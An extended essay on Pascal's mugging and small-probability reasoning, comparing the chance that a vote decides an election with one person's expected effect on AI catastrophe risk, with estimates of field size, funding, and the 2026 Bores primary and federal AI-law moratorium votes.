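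Robert Wiblin's *If elections aren't a Pascal's mugging, existential risk shouldn't be either* (2012) uses this kind of addition to object to any cut-off. (An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or a comparably lasting disaster.) Suppose the cut-off is 1 in 10 million, and each person who joins a project adds a 1 in 100 million chance that it succeeds. Under this rule, one person considering the project alone should stay out of it. A hundred people considering it together have about a 1 in a million chance, so they should go ahead, although each person's contribution and its expected benefit are the same. A discounter can reply that a group deciding as one is in a different position from any of its members. But the group can go ahead only if each member does what the rule forbids them to do individually.

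Wiblin puts a campaign volunteer's chance of swinging a US presidential election between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in 10 million. He guesses that a talented person who devotes their life to averting a major global catastrophe has a chance of success "only an order of magnitude or two lower", or somewhere between 1 in a million and 1 in a billion, and he thinks the payoff is many orders of magnitude larger. He has never heard anyone dismiss campaigning merely because it combines a low probability with a high payoff, though he says people may doubt that it is worth the effort. He sees no point between the two cases at which to stop trusting expected value. He asks readers to grant his guess about catastrophes for the sake of a short post.

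### How to count one choice

People already take a lot of trouble over chances of about one in a million. In *Most small probabilities aren't pascalian*, Gregory Lewis argues from this that worries about Pascal's mugging are misplaced at or above that level. Jet engines fail about once in 400,000 flight hours, and he puts the chance of a fatal crash from engine failure below one in a million per flight. Pilots still practise for engine failure in simulators and plan for it before each take-off. A pilot who skipped the briefing would probably still cope, so each precaution removes only part of an already tiny risk.

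His other main examples are voting and asteroid defence. If a voter's chance of being decisive is between 1/N and 10/N, where N is the number of voters, then ignoring chances below one in a million would rule out voting to change the outcome in any election with more than 10 million voters. The chance that an asteroid large enough to kill everyone will hit Earth in a given century is between one in 10 million and one in a million, and most people are glad that astronomers look for such asteroids.

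These examples are not equally strong. The voting example can't persuade someone who thinks voting is irrational. Asteroid surveys also look for smaller objects, which hit more often, so public support for them may have little to do with the one-in-a-million risk. Airlines operate millions of flights a year, so someone who discounts small chances can say that without pilots' training, a crash somewhere would be likely.

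Lewis anticipates that last reply and gives his own example of crossing the road without looking. He assumes that 70 million people in Britain each cross one road a day, that about 2,000 injuries result each year, and that not looking makes the risk a hundred times higher. Extending his figures to longer periods gives the following.

| What counts as one choice | Chance of injury from not looking |
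|---|---|
| One crossing | 1 in 130,000 |
| Two weeks of crossings | 1 in 9,000 |
| A year of crossings | 1 in 350 |
| 60 years of crossings | 1 in 6 |

If chances below Buffon's threshold of 1 in 10,000 can be ignored, a pedestrian has no reason to look before any single crossing, but does have a reason to adopt a policy of looking before every crossing for the next two weeks. If everyone in Britain considered each crossing separately in this way, there would be 200,000 injuries a year instead of 2,000.

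Someone who ignores small chances can also end up ignoring a large risk by dividing it finely enough. Kosonen cites Ord's estimate of a 1 in 30 chance that an engineered pandemic will cause an existential catastrophe within a hundred years. Spread evenly over the century, that is about 1 in 26 million per hour. A person who ignores one-in-a-million chances and considers each hour separately would ignore the whole risk. Barrington (2022), in *Deontological decision theory*, argues that discounting can't avoid depending on how someone divides up the possibilities.

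Lewis ends up with a looser rule, that a chance is large enough if it reaches one in a million "on at least one reasonable way to slice it". On this rule, a vote with a 1 in 60 million chance of being decisive passes if it is reasonable to count a few hundred like-minded voters as making one choice. The mugger's offer doesn't pass so easily. His story about magic powers is no more likely to be true if a billion people hand over their wallets than if one person does, and if it is false they all lose their money. Grouping attempts raises the chance of success only when they can succeed separately, like precautions against different accidents, or when they contribute to the same total, like votes.

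### The discounter's best answer

The philosopher Richard Yetter Chappell gives an example, which Rethink Priorities discuss, that combines the grouping problem with very high stakes. An asteroid is about to end all life on Earth, and a billion people could each take a moderately burdensome step that lowers the chance of extinction by one in a billion. If everyone ignores chances below 1 in 100 million, nobody acts. But if each step is firing a missile with an independent one-in-a-billion chance of hitting the asteroid, firing all of them gives a 63% chance of at least one hit.

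The best reply is to give up the fixed threshold. Rethink Priorities distinguish a small chance that comes from a well-understood process, such as a run of coin tosses, from a small degree of belief that reflects ignorance of how the world works. They compare evidence to a ruler marked only in centimetres. Someone using it can't tell a board 10.4 cm wide from one 10.6 cm wide. Similarly, we can't tell from the evidence about muggers whether a chance is one in a quadrillion or zero, so a person may round it down to zero. The chance in the missile example still counts, because everyone is assumed to know what it is.

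This answer explains why the threshold should be where it is, and it allows the same person to look before crossing the road and refuse the mugger. It also implies that a voter in New Hampshire couldn't reasonably round the chance of a tie down to zero, since a simulation and a simple count give similar estimates of it. A voter in the District of Columbia could, because the estimate there depends almost entirely on the assumed shape of the forecast's tail.

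The reply is less convincing when the chance is uncertain and the stakes are enormous. Suppose a missile's chance of hitting the asteroid could be anywhere from zero to 1 in 900 million. Rethink Priorities admit that rounding down looks reckless here. They suggest acting on a higher figure in the range, because losing the Earth is much worse than wasting a missile. That works only if the unlikely outcomes are mostly good. If terrorists might steal the missile and use it to steer the asteroid towards Earth, the missile has a tiny chance of saving the Earth and a tiny chance of destroying it, and there is little evidence about which is larger.

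### Why a high risk of catastrophe doesn't settle it

When someone calls work on AI safety a Pascal's mugging, a common reply is that an AI catastrophe isn't improbable. Lewis similarly says that such worries are unlikely to apply to attempts to reduce a risk of 1 in 10 or 1 in 100. In April 2026 the philosopher Elliott Thornley argued that a person deciding what to do should instead consider the chance that they will avert the catastrophe, which can be tiny even if the catastrophe is likely.

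In Thornley's example, everyone knows that God will toss a coin at the end of time and send everyone to heaven if it lands heads and to hell if it lands tails. A stranger in a dark alley offers to make it land heads in exchange for a wallet. The chance that he can do it is 1 in a "bajillion", but the coin will determine the fate of 10 bajillion people. Half the time it would have landed heads anyway, so handing over the wallet saves five people from hell in expectation. When his victim objects that this is a Pascal's mugging, the stranger answers that it can't be, because the chance of hell is 50%. Thornley thinks nobody should find this convincing, because the chance of hell is about 50% whether or not the victim pays, and paying almost certainly changes nothing.

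He is right that the stranger's answer fails. The example also rules out what Kosonen calls tail discounting, which means ranking the possible outcomes from worst to best and ignoring those at either end if they are improbable enough. This otherwise looks attractive because it avoids the problem of dividing outcomes too finely. But heaven and hell each have about a 50% chance here, so a tail discounter would ignore neither. They would hand over the wallet because paying makes heaven very slightly more likely.

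To refuse, the discounter has to ignore small chances of making a difference, a version of discounting that Kosonen also describes. In one possible state of the world, the catastrophe happens whatever a given person does. In another, it doesn't happen whatever they do, and in a third, their action decides it. If the third is improbable enough, they ignore it. Kosonen considers this the strongest of the three discounting arguments she examines against work on existential risk, but following the same rule lets the asteroid hit. She argues that if the discounter fixes the rule by considering what everyone could do together, people working on existential risk can do the same, since together they plausibly have a real chance of making a difference. Whether they do depends on how much a joint effort could achieve, which they can't work out from the arithmetic of small chances.

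A high risk of AI catastrophe is a better argument for government action than for individual action, because a government can plausibly change a large risk by a noticeable amount. The claim that one person can affect the risk needs its own defence, and Thornley gives a brief one. He thinks the outcome is still very uncertain, and that almost any reader is at most about four acquaintances away from presidents and the heads of AI companies, so can influence them indirectly. He concludes that the chance of making a difference is far higher than 1 in a bajillion, and high enough to matter.

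The first part is easy to accept, because almost any chance is better than one in a bajillion. The second doesn't follow from the number of acquaintances. If each person in a chain of four has a 1 in 10 chance of changing the next one's mind, the chance that the message reaches the leader is 1 in 10,000. At 1 in 100 per step it is 1 in 100 million, and at 1 in 1,000 it is 1 in a trillion. The leader's decision must also be what averts the catastrophe, and the chance that the same effort causes one must be subtracted. Other estimates of one person's effect use more evidence than this.

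### How far the voting case reaches

In a competitive state, a vote has roughly a one-in-a-million to one-in-100-million chance of deciding a presidential election. Past results support estimates of that size, and the effects of many votes add up. Someone who thinks such a vote is worth casting for its effect can't dismiss another project just because its chance of success is in the same range. They can still object that the other project requires too much sacrifice, since voting, like wearing a seatbelt, takes little effort. *Some thoughts on fanaticism* agrees with the philosophers Greaves and MacAskill that wearing a seatbelt isn't fanatical, but denies that this justifies arbitrary sacrifices for one-in-a-million odds.

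Voting provides no similar support for acting on a chance of one in a trillion. Wiblin's range for work on catastrophes runs from one in a million to one in a billion, and its lower end is ten times below the smallest of these chances. Much smaller chances can arise without magic. *Pascal's Mugger Strikes Again* (2021), by Dylan Balfour, describes a stranger in a pub who asks a descendant of Pascal to buy him a pint. The mugging relies on realistic but minute chances that everyday actions will affect the future of humanity. Wiblin is right that there is no obvious place to stop between the election and the catastrophe, but the same is true of the 50,000 trades, and a person who accepts all of them ends up dead.

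## The same calculation for work on AI safety

Wiblin guessed that a talented person's chance of averting a major catastrophe is between one in a million and one in a billion. The formula for a vote can be used to calculate an estimate of this kind from stated assumptions, once each of its terms has a counterpart in AI safety work.

| In an election | In work on AI safety |
|---|---|
| One vote | One more person working in the field for ten years, or the money to pay for one |
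| The number of votes that makes a tie | The amount of work at which an AI catastrophe is just averted |
| The forecast of the result | Beliefs about how much work that is |
| *d*, the chance that one vote is decisive | *d*, the net shift in risk from one more unit of work |
| *B*, the benefit if the better candidate wins | *B*, the benefit if there is no catastrophe |

(Ten years is an arbitrary stand-in for the time left in which work can affect the outcome.)

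Voters know the threshold for winning an election but not how many votes each candidate will get. In AI safety, people can roughly estimate how much work the field will do, but nobody knows how much would be enough to avert a catastrophe. The chance of making the difference is calculated the same way in both cases, because an extra vote or unit of work matters only if the total would otherwise have fallen just short.

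Suppose 10,000 people will work on AI safety over the next ten years. Someone who has thought about the problem believes that this may already be enough to avert catastrophe, or that no number would be, but gives a 1% probability to the number needed being between 10,000 and 20,000. Doubling the field would then cut the risk of catastrophe by one percentage point. If that 1% is spread evenly over the 10,000 possible thresholds, each additional person has a one-in-a-million chance of making the difference. The calculation for the million-voter election was the same, with a 10.6% probability spread over 10,000 totals.

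Newcomers decide whether to join beforehand, when only the probability of making the difference matters, so nobody needs to know which of them makes it. If the threshold were 13,412 people and exactly that many took part, every one of them would have been necessary, like each of the 23,352 people who voted for Auguste in Terrebonne. They would never find out, because there is no count to check when a catastrophe doesn't happen.

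There may be no sharp threshold, and each extra piece of work may instead make a catastrophe slightly less likely. As with recounts and lawsuits in close elections, the average effect per person stays the same. Someone who can't tell whether their contribution is above or below average should use the average.

A contribution can also do harm, so *d* has to be a net figure. A person with a 2 in a million chance of averting a catastrophe and a 0.6 in a million chance of causing one has a net effect of 1.4 in a million. A safety technique might do harm by making a dangerous system look safe enough to release, for example. People in the field widely agree that some respected projects increase the risk, but disagree about which ones.

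### Average and marginal effect

The figure of one in a million is an average over 10,000 newcomers. The first of them probably achieve more than the last, because a field tends to take up its most promising projects first. A common way to model this is with logarithmic returns, which means that every doubling of the field cuts the risk by the same amount. If *r* is the cut from one doubling and *K* is the number of people already in the field, one more person cuts the risk by about

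*d* ≈ *r* / (*K* × ln 2) ≈ 1.44 × *r* / *K*

If each doubling of a field of 10,000 people cuts the risk by one percentage point, the first newcomer reduces the risk by 1.44 in a million and the 10,000th by 0.72 in a million. Logarithmic returns mean that the threshold is as likely to be between 10,000 and 20,000 people as between 20,000 and 40,000, although the first range is half as wide.

Using the average effect of people already in the field is a worse mistake. Suppose the field grew from 100 people to 10,000. That is about 6.6 doublings, so it cut the risk by 6.6 percentage points, or 6.7 in a million for each person added. The next person would cut it by only 1.44 in a million, so giving the average as a reason to join overstates a new person's effect more than fourfold.

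The estimate can also be too low if safety work needs a critical mass. A team that needs one more engineer to test a new model in time would gain more from that engineer than from its average member. Logarithmic returns are a reasonable default assumption for a whole field, but a poor way to estimate the value of filling a particular vacancy.

The formula also assumes a net addition to the field, which isn't the same as getting a job in it. Many fellowships that train AI safety researchers accept fewer than 3% of applicants. If a successful applicant displaces someone who would have done 90% as well, and who then leaves the field, the net addition is a tenth of a person. Organisations find it much harder to hire experienced research managers and heads of operations, and someone who fills such a post may add more than one person's work by making it possible to hire others. Support work also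 counts, since an assistant who raises a leading researcher's output by 20% adds a fifth of what that researcher contributes.

### An illustrative example

The inputs so far are illustrative, so the result is too. If 10,000 people work in the field and returns are logarithmic, with each doubling of the field cutting the risk by one percentage point, one more person reduces the risk by about 1.4 in a million. If a catastrophe would kill all 8.2 billion people now alive, that person saves about 12,000 lives in expectation. This average reflects a roughly 1 in 700,000 chance of saving everyone, and the person will almost certainly save nobody.

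The percentage point is the input with the least evidence. Some people who make such estimates suggest that doubling the total effort ever put into the problem would remove 5–10% of the existing risk. That is one to two percentage points if the risk is 20%, but only 0.1 to 0.2 if the risk is 2%. Thornley is right that a high risk doesn't establish that one person can affect it, but under this assumption a higher risk makes each person's effect larger.

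The next table changes one input at a time by a factor of ten.

| Input | Low value | Expected lives saved | High value | Expected lives saved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cut in risk from doubling the field | 0.1 points | 1,200 | 10 points | 120,000 |
| People already in the field | 1,000 | 120,000 | 100,000 | 1,200 |
| Lives at stake | 820 million | 1,200 | 82 billion | 120,000 |

The low figure for lives at stake could represent a catastrophe that kills a tenth of humanity, and the high one requires counting some people who aren't born yet. One person saves 12 lives in expectation if all three inputs are ten times less favourable, and 12 million if all three are ten times more favourable. The net shift in risk, which depends only on the first two inputs, ranges from about 1 in 70 million to 1 in 7,000.

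Whether the work is justified depends on what else the same resources could do. If one person's work costs $200,000 a year, ten years cost $2 million, and saving 12,000 lives in expectation costs about $170 per life. The charities recommended by the evaluator GiveWell save a life for roughly $5,000, so they would save about 400 people with $2 million. The safety work saves more lives in expectation if it reduces the risk by more than 1 in 20 million on net.

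The example's cost of $170 per life is about one-thirtieth of GiveWell's figure. The conclusion would still hold if any one input were wrong by a factor of ten, which would raise the cost to $1,700 per life, but not if two were, which would raise it to $17,000. The margin is thinner than it looks because GiveWell's figure is based on the measured effects of programmes, while the percentage point is not.

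### Few contributors, many beneficiaries

In an election, voters and beneficiaries are largely the same people, so the size of the population cancels. It doesn't cancel here. If *N* is the number of people alive and *b* is the average benefit to each of averting a catastrophe, one more person's work is worth

*d* × *N* × *b* ≈ 1.44 × *r* × (*N*/*K*) × *b*

The formula for a vote has the same shape:

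½ × *f*(½) × (*N*/*n*) × *b*

Edlin and colleagues' example had three citizens for every voter (*N*/*n*), whereas there are 820,000 people alive for every person in the field (*N*/*K*). If the world's population doubled and the field stayed the same size, the value of joining would double too.

The first part of each formula is larger for voting. In the million-voter election with a favourite at 52%, it is half the height of the forecast curve at 50%, or 5.3. For safety work it is 1.44 × *r*, or 0.0144, which is nearly 370 times smaller because it is so uncertain whether the amount of work makes any difference, whereas votes certainly decide elections. But safety work has so many more beneficiaries per contributor that an extra person's work is still worth more than a vote. With three citizens per voter, a vote in that election is worth 16 times the average person's benefit, and one more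 person in AI safety is worth 12,000 times that benefit.

However, the AI safety work takes ten years, while voting takes about an hour. Ten years of full-time work is about 20,000 hours, so each hour is worth only 0.6 average benefits, compared with 5.5 for the average American vote in 2008. Voting therefore produces more average benefits per hour, and the case for safety work depends on how much larger each of its benefits is. At Barnett's $500 per citizen, the vote was worth $2,750. An hour of safety work is worth 0.6 of a life, which is more than the vote was worth unless a life is worth less than about $4,700. The two seldom compete, since a person can vote only once in each election.

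### How large the field is

The result depends directly on how many people already do this work, because *K* is in the denominator. *How many people are working (directly) on reducing existential risk from AI?* (Hilton, 2023) raised 80,000 Hours' estimate from 300 full-time workers to 400. A 2025 count across organisations found about 1,100 people, roughly 600 in technical research and 500 in policy, advocacy and related work.

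That count is probably too low. It leaves out university researchers who do safety work outside safety organisations, and several Chinese groups. It also overcounts staff at some broad institutes, where only a fraction work on the risks of advanced AI. Benjamin Todd, a co-founder of 80,000 Hours, is "pretty confident" that thousands of people, but not tens of thousands, work on misalignment, the danger that AI systems pursue goals their developers didn't intend.

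| People in the field | Net shift in risk from one more person | Expected present lives saved |
|---|---|---|
| 400 | 36 in a million | 300,000 |
| 1,100 | 13 in a million | 107,000 |
| 3,000 | 4.8 in a million | 39,000 |
| 10,000 | 1.4 in a million | 12,000 |

(All rows assume that doubling the field cuts the risk by one percentage point.)

The 10,000 in the example is therefore higher than most current estimates, but someone joining now will spend most of those ten years in a larger field. In the 2025 count, the number of technical staff was growing by about 21% a year. If the whole field grew at that rate from 1,100, it would reach about 7,400 people in ten years.

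Funding is growing much faster. Coefficient Giving, the field's largest funder, reports in *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026) that it committed $168 million to technical AI safety, security and fieldbuilding in 2024 and $351 million in 2025, and is on track for more than $1 billion in 2026. It committed $352 million in August 2026 alone. The figures for the 13 funders listed in Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026) add up to about $570 million in 2025 and an expected $1.85 billion in 2026. Both totals are rough, because many entries are estimates and some money is counted twice when one funder gives to another. They also leave out AI companies' spending on their own safety teams.

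The same formula applies to money. Suppose the field spends $1.85 billion a year for ten years, returns are logarithmic, and doubling that spending would cut the risk by one percentage point. An extra $1 million would then cut the risk by about 0.8 in a million and save about 6,400 people alive today in expectation. At the 2025 level of funding, the same donation would have cut the risk by 2.5 in a million. One year of expected growth in funding therefore removes more than two-thirds of the value of an extra dollar.

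People and money aren't interchangeable, however. Coefficient Giving says staff time is the main thing keeping it from scaling its impact, and that it sees more promising projects than people to work on them. If that is right, a capable person who joins the field may now do more for it than a donation equal to their salary, and an extra dollar is worth less if there is nobody to hire with it.

### Published estimates

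In 2023 Nikola Jurkovic proposed measuring AI safety work in microdooms, where one microdoom is a one-in-a-million chance of existential catastrophe. He calculated how many microdooms one person averts, using three simple models that all assume the risk from AI is above 20%.

| Model | Assumptions | Microdooms averted per person |
|---|---|---|
| Logarithmic returns | The field has 350 people, and growing from almost nobody to 100,000 would cut the risk by 20 points | 49 |
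| Linear returns | Growing from 350 people to 10,000 would cut the risk by 10 points | 10 |
| Unequal contributions | The existing 350 people cut the risk by 10 points, and a tenth of them do 90% of the good | Median 31, mean 286 |

The third model gives the average effect of people already in the field, which is ten percentage points divided by 350. For the reasons given above, this mean does not show what a newcomer would add. A mean can also be misleading when contributions are very unequal. In this model, the person at the 90th percentile averts 269 microdooms, which is less than the mean, so more than nine people in ten are below average.

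The logarithmic model is close to the illustrative example, since cutting the risk by 20 percentage points as the field grows from one person to 100,000 works out at 1.2 points per doubling. The published figure is 49 microdooms rather than 1.4 mainly because the field had only 350 people. With nothing else changed, the same model gives 16 microdooms for a field of 1,100 people and 1.7 for a field of 10,000.

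Jurkovic concluded that one additional professional averts at least one microdoom, which he equated with 8,000 present lives, or $40 million at $5,000 a life. "At least" is too strong, because all three models assume that the field can remove 10 or 20 percentage points of risk, and it might be able to remove only one or two. With a tenth of the assumed reduction and a field of 10,000 people, the logarithmic model gives 0.17 microdooms, or about 1,400 lives. This is still more than the 400 lives that the same money would save through GiveWell's charities.

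A calculation from 2026 estimates the effect of an early-career researcher by multiplying several factors, including the risk from AI, how tractable the problem is and whether someone else would have done the work anyway. After publishing it, its author couldn't find the source of one input, a figure of 0.75%. He had used an AI model to find sources and thinks he probably didn't check that number. He now endorses the result only as a demonstration of what a set of sceptical assumptions implies. Because the calculation multiplies guesses together, one bad guess can make the whole result unreliable. Correcting the 0.75% figure would apparently make safety work look better.

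The economist Charles Jones starts from the other end and asks how much a society should spend to reduce the risk. He counts only people alive today. In a discussion of *AI safety remains underfunded by more than 3 OOMs* (orders of magnitude), one reader suggests that he does so to persuade policymakers, who already use a standard value for a life when they decide how much to spend on safety. In his model, the best level of spending satisfies

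*s* / (1 − *s*) = η × δ × *v*

Here *s* is the share of a year's income to spend, δ is the risk of catastrophe, η is the percentage by which that risk falls when spending rises by 1%, and *v* is the value of a person's remaining life, measured in years of consumption. With Jones's deliberately low values of η = 0.01, δ = 1% and *v* = 180, the right-hand side is 0.018, so society should spend about 1.8% of a year's income. For the United States, with an annual income of around $30 trillion, that is more than $500 billion, nearly 300 times what the funders in Manifund's bulletin expect to give in 2026.

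Jones's inputs are far more pessimistic than those in the illustrative example. If they held at the field's present size, doubling effort would cut the risk by only 0.007 percentage points. One more person in a field of 10,000 would cut it by one in 100 million and save about 80 people alive today in expectation, at roughly $24,000 per life.

That price is a bargain by the standard of American government agencies, which value preventing one death at around $10 million. It is poor by GiveWell's standard, since the same money would save five times as many people through its charities. Jones's calculation therefore supports much more public spending on AI safety, even on pessimistic assumptions. It doesn't show that AI safety is the best option for a donor or a person choosing a career, just as voting can be worth the time it takes without being the best use of that time.

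### Counting future generations

All of these figures leave out people who aren't born yet. Jones notes that including them would raise the spending he recommends. The size of the increase depends on how long humanity would otherwise last, and there is very little evidence about that.

| Who counts | Lives at stake | Expected lives saved by one more person |
|---|---|---|
| People alive now | 8.2 billion | 12,000 |
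| Future people, if humanity lasts another 600 years on average | 60 billion | 90,000 |
| Future people, if humanity lasts a million years | 100 trillion | 150 million |
| Future people, if humanity fills the Milky Way | 10³⁶ | 10³⁰ |

The two middle rows assume a constant population of 8.2 billion and lives of 80 years. The last row uses a figure from Greaves and MacAskill's work on the long-term future. All the rows use the same probability, 1.4 in a million.

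The 600-year figure is based on the assumption that the danger never passes. Ord puts the risk of existential catastrophe from all causes at about 1 in 6 over the next hundred years. If every later century were as dangerous, humanity would last about six centuries on average. Averting an AI catastrophe would then secure only a few more centuries before another catastrophe, and counting future people would multiply the benefit by about seven. The enormous figures in the last two rows are correct only if humanity is fairly safe once it gets through the present period.

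Jurkovic's unit, the microdoom, measures a change in the total risk of existential catastrophe, however long that risk lasts. Two people may therefore agree that a project cuts the risk of an AI catastrophe over the next ten years by one in a million, but disagree about how many microdooms it averts, because one expects later dangers to destroy humanity anyway.

Which row to use also depends on a moral question. People who think a possible person loses nothing by never being born will use only the first row when the catastrophe is extinction. The other rows are for people who think extinction would be much worse because future generations would never live.

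When only present people count, work that costs $2 million has to reduce the risk by more than 1 in 20 million, on net, to compete with GiveWell's charities. The person deciding whether to do it therefore has to show that their chance is roughly in the range of a swing-state voter's. When future people count too, a reduction of 1 in 250 billion is enough if humanity has a million years ahead of it, and 1 in 10³³ is enough if it will fill the Milky Way. That last chance is far smaller than the 1 in 10 quadrillion that Pascal gave his mugger.

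## Elections, donations and petitions that bear on AI policy

A contribution to AI safety can itself be a vote, or an attempt to win votes for a candidate who would regulate AI. The estimates for safety work started from a guess about how much a whole field can achieve. Elections offer a firmer start, because polls and past results give some idea of the chance of changing who wins. But the winner still has to do something about the risk, so a full estimate multiplies three things:

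net shift in risk = chance of changing who wins × chance that the winner changes a law × reduction in risk from that law

The second link includes only changes that the losing candidate wouldn't have made. The third is negative if the law does more harm than good.

Only the first link, the effect on who wins an election, can be measured in much detail, using past margins, turnout and experiments on campaign advertising. The bills a candidate has sponsored give some evidence on the second, a legislator's influence on a law, but that influence is mostly exercised in private negotiation. Nobody has data on the third, whether the law prevents an AI catastrophe, because no such catastrophe has happened and the laws meant to prevent one are new.

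### The primary in New York's 12th district

New York's 12th congressional district, in Manhattan, is so Democratic that the winner of the Democratic primary is almost certain to win the seat. Alex Bores, a state legislator who had sponsored the RAISE Act, was a candidate in the primary of 23 June 2026. The version of the act that the legislature passed required companies that spend over $100 million on training a model to follow a safety plan and report safety incidents. It also barred them from releasing a model that creates an unreasonable risk of killing or seriously injuring 100 people or doing $1 billion of damage. The governor signed a modified version in December 2025.

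Bores lost to another state legislator, Micah Lasher. With most of the vote counted, Lasher had 39% and Bores 35%, according to Jewish Insider's *Micah Lasher, experienced lawmaker with close ties to Jewish community, wins race* (2026). About 90,000 people voted in each of the district's 2020, 2022 and 2024 primaries. At that turnout, a four-point margin is about 3,600 votes.

Super PACs, which can raise and spend unlimited sums but may not coordinate with a candidate, spent $27 million on the race, according to Our Town Downtown's *Micah Lasher Clinches NY-12 Dem Nomination in Crowded Race*. That is about $300 per voter at the same turnout. Scripps News' *AI interest groups pour tens of millions of dollars into 2026 election* cites federal filings showing that a committee called Think Big spent over $8 million against Bores. Most of its money came from Leading the Future, a super PAC whose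 donors include OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and the investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz. The network of Public First Action, which got half of its $80 million from the AI company Anthropic, had spent about $600,000 supporting Bores by March.

### What a donation could do

In *Consider donating to Alex Bores, author of the RAISE Act* (2025), Eric Neyman gave Bores a 20% chance of winning as of 20 October 2025, the day Bores announced his campaign. Neyman estimated, in four steps, that every $85,000 donated that day would raise that chance by one percentage point.

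1. He guessed that Lasher would get about 35% of the vote and Bores 25%, with a lot of uncertainty around both figures. In a simple model of the race, this gave Bores a 1.6% chance of losing by fewer than 1,000 votes.
2. He guessed that $300 of advertising wins one vote. An extra $300,000 would then win 1,000 votes and add 1.6 points to Bores's chances, or one point for about $190,000.
3. Strong early fundraising attracts endorsements and discourages rivals, so he counted money given on the first day as 2.5 times as valuable. That cut the price of a point to about $75,000.
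4. Donations to Bores might provoke the AI industry's super PAC into spending more against him. Neyman took off 10% for this, which brought the price to $85,000.

The first step implies that one extra vote had about a 1 in 60,000 chance of electing Bores, over a hundred times the chance that a vote in a swing state would decide the 2008 presidential election. The price of a vote is much less certain. Michael Dickens, in *Epistemic spot check* (2025), rebuilt the calculation with a range for each input and found that the price mattered most. His middle estimates for the price of a percentage point run from $36,000 to $380,000, while Neyman's ran from $40,000 to $170,000. Dickens also thought the 10% discount was too small. Neyman had guessed that a super PAC drawn into the race by the donations would spend about $2 million, a quarter of what Think Big spent.

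By April 2026, Neyman had raised his estimate of Bores's chance of winning to 30% but lowered his estimate of how much a donation would help. In *Update on the Alex Bores campaign*, he estimated that $3,500, the most one person could give for the primary, would add about five votes and raise Bores's chance of winning by a little over 0.01 percentage points. The same donation on the first day would have raised it by 0.04 points. Each vote was now more valuable because the race looked closer, but donations could no longer build early momentum, and outside groups had spent so much that further advertising achieved less.

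Tom Smith, who volunteered for the campaign, was more optimistic about the value of a vote. He thought 250 votes would raise the chance of winning by one percentage point, or 1 in 25,000 per vote, and that a good canvasser wins a vote every three hours. He also reports that, across districts, about 2% of primaries for open seats are decided by 100 votes or fewer. In the 12th district, the chance of a result that close was only about 0.4% if the winning margin was equally likely to be anything from 0 to 30 points, as in Neyman's roughest model.

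Neyman estimated the other two links as well, in the form of four numbers.

| Factor | Neyman's figure |
|---|---|
| Difference to existential risk between wise and unwise US government decisions on AI | 5 percentage points |
| Share of those decisions, by importance, that belongs to Congress | 10% |
| Improvement in Congress's decisions if Bores is a member | 2% |
| Allowance for what he might do elsewhere, for instance in the cabinet | × 2 |

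Multiplying these gives a 1 in 5,000 reduction in risk if Bores won. A first-day donation of $3,500 had about a 1 in 2,400 chance of electing him, so it cut the risk by about 1 in 12 million. In April the same donation cut it by about 1 in 50 million. If the catastrophe would kill everyone alive, the April donation still saved about 160 lives in expectation, at around $20 each, compared with $5,000 each for GiveWell's charities.

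The three percentages in the table are guesses, though, and if each is six times too high, the advantage over GiveWell's charities nearly disappears. The 2% is perhaps the hardest to defend, because it depends on how Bores differs from whoever would otherwise hold the seat. If a rival would vote for the same bills, Bores could make a difference only through his expertise and initiative. Neyman argued that a member who makes AI safety a priority might get $1 billion for it into a $7 trillion budget, or improve the wording of a larger AI bill. But Bores had praised a Californian law as a way to win the AI race, and a commenter on Neyman's post worried that he might make weak regulation more likely and strong regulation less likely.

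In December 2025 Neyman rated donations to Bores about 25 times as good as donations to standard AI safety charities. That ratio is subject to all the uncertainty in the table, and it leaves out a risk to donors. Political donations in the United States are public, and Neyman suspected that the Trump administration was rejecting some job applicants because they had given to Democrats. He therefore advised most AI safety researchers who hadn't recently given to Democrats not to make small donations, such as $250. Voters don't face this risk because ballots are secret.

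### What the defeat says about the estimate

Neyman always thought Bores would probably lose. A single defeat is unsurprising whether the true chance of winning was 10%, 20% or 30%, and a win wouldn't have confirmed his forecast either. Testing forecasts like his would require checking many of them to see whether candidates given a 20% chance win about a fifth of the time.

The margin is slightly more informative than the result. Bores's share was ten points above Neyman's first guess, and the four-point gap fits the view that the race had become closer. Polls had been little help because they disagreed widely. Transformer's *Both sides claim the lead in AI’s high-stakes midterm race* reported in March that Public First Action's poll had Bores in the lead with 20%, while Leading the Future's had him at 11% and Lasher, the eventual winner, at 6%. A wide forecast was therefore reasonable.

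In hindsight, no single donor or volunteer could have changed the winner. If each $3,500 donation won five votes, changing the result would have taken about 720 more donors. Before the primary, Smith predicted that supporters would feel short-changed by a loss of 2,000 votes or more. He pointed out that a comfortable win would have made their efforts just as unnecessary.

It is also unclear whether Bores lost because of the AI industry's spending, although he blamed AI "oligarchs". Smith met voters whom the attack ads had put off. Neyman thought in April that the ads had helped Bores on balance, because they brought him national news coverage. The former mayor Michael Bloomberg spent $10 million supporting Lasher, more than Think Big spent against Bores.

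Other politicians may still draw a lesson from the result. Neyman thinks Leading the Future attacked Bores, an underdog, so that it could take credit for his defeat and scare other legislators away from regulating AI. He expected these legislators to react very differently to a 1% win and a 1% loss, although the two results would be almost the same evidence about how much the ads mattered. If he is right, a decisive vote in this primary would have affected AI policy even if Bores then achieved nothing in Congress.

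### Where the vote on state AI laws was close

The second link is hard to estimate partly because a legislature's final count can be a poor guide to how close the decision was. In May 2025 the US House of Representatives passed a budget bill by 215 votes to 214. The bill included a ten-year moratorium on enforcing state AI laws, which would have stopped New York from enforcing the RAISE Act. Less than two weeks later Marjorie Taylor Greene, a Republican who had voted for the bill, said that she hadn't known about the moratorium and would have voted no if she had. Her vote was decisive by the official count, but if party leaders had known of her objection, they would probably have changed the text or found another vote.

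On 1 July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 for an amendment that removed the moratorium. For the amendment to fail, 49 of the 99 would have had to switch sides, so no senator's vote was close to decisive. Two days earlier the moratorium had looked much safer, because Ted Cruz, its main champion in the Senate, had reached a compromise with Marsha Blackburn, a Republican critic from Tennessee. Under the compromise, the moratorium would last five years and exempt some state laws, including those that protect children online or stop AI systems from copying people's voices. Tennessee, which has a large music industry, had passed a law against such copying in 2024.

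Blackburn abandoned the deal on 30 June and joined the Democrat Maria Cantwell in proposing to remove the moratorium. Democrats and their allies held 47 seats, so they needed four Republicans. Blackburn was one, and Josh Hawley, who had opposed the moratorium for weeks, was another. Nobody knows how many other Republicans would have voted for removal if Blackburn had kept to the compromise, because the Senate never voted on the compromise. After she left, even Cruz voted to remove the moratorium. Its supporters presumably expected to lose and saw no point in going on record for an unpopular measure.

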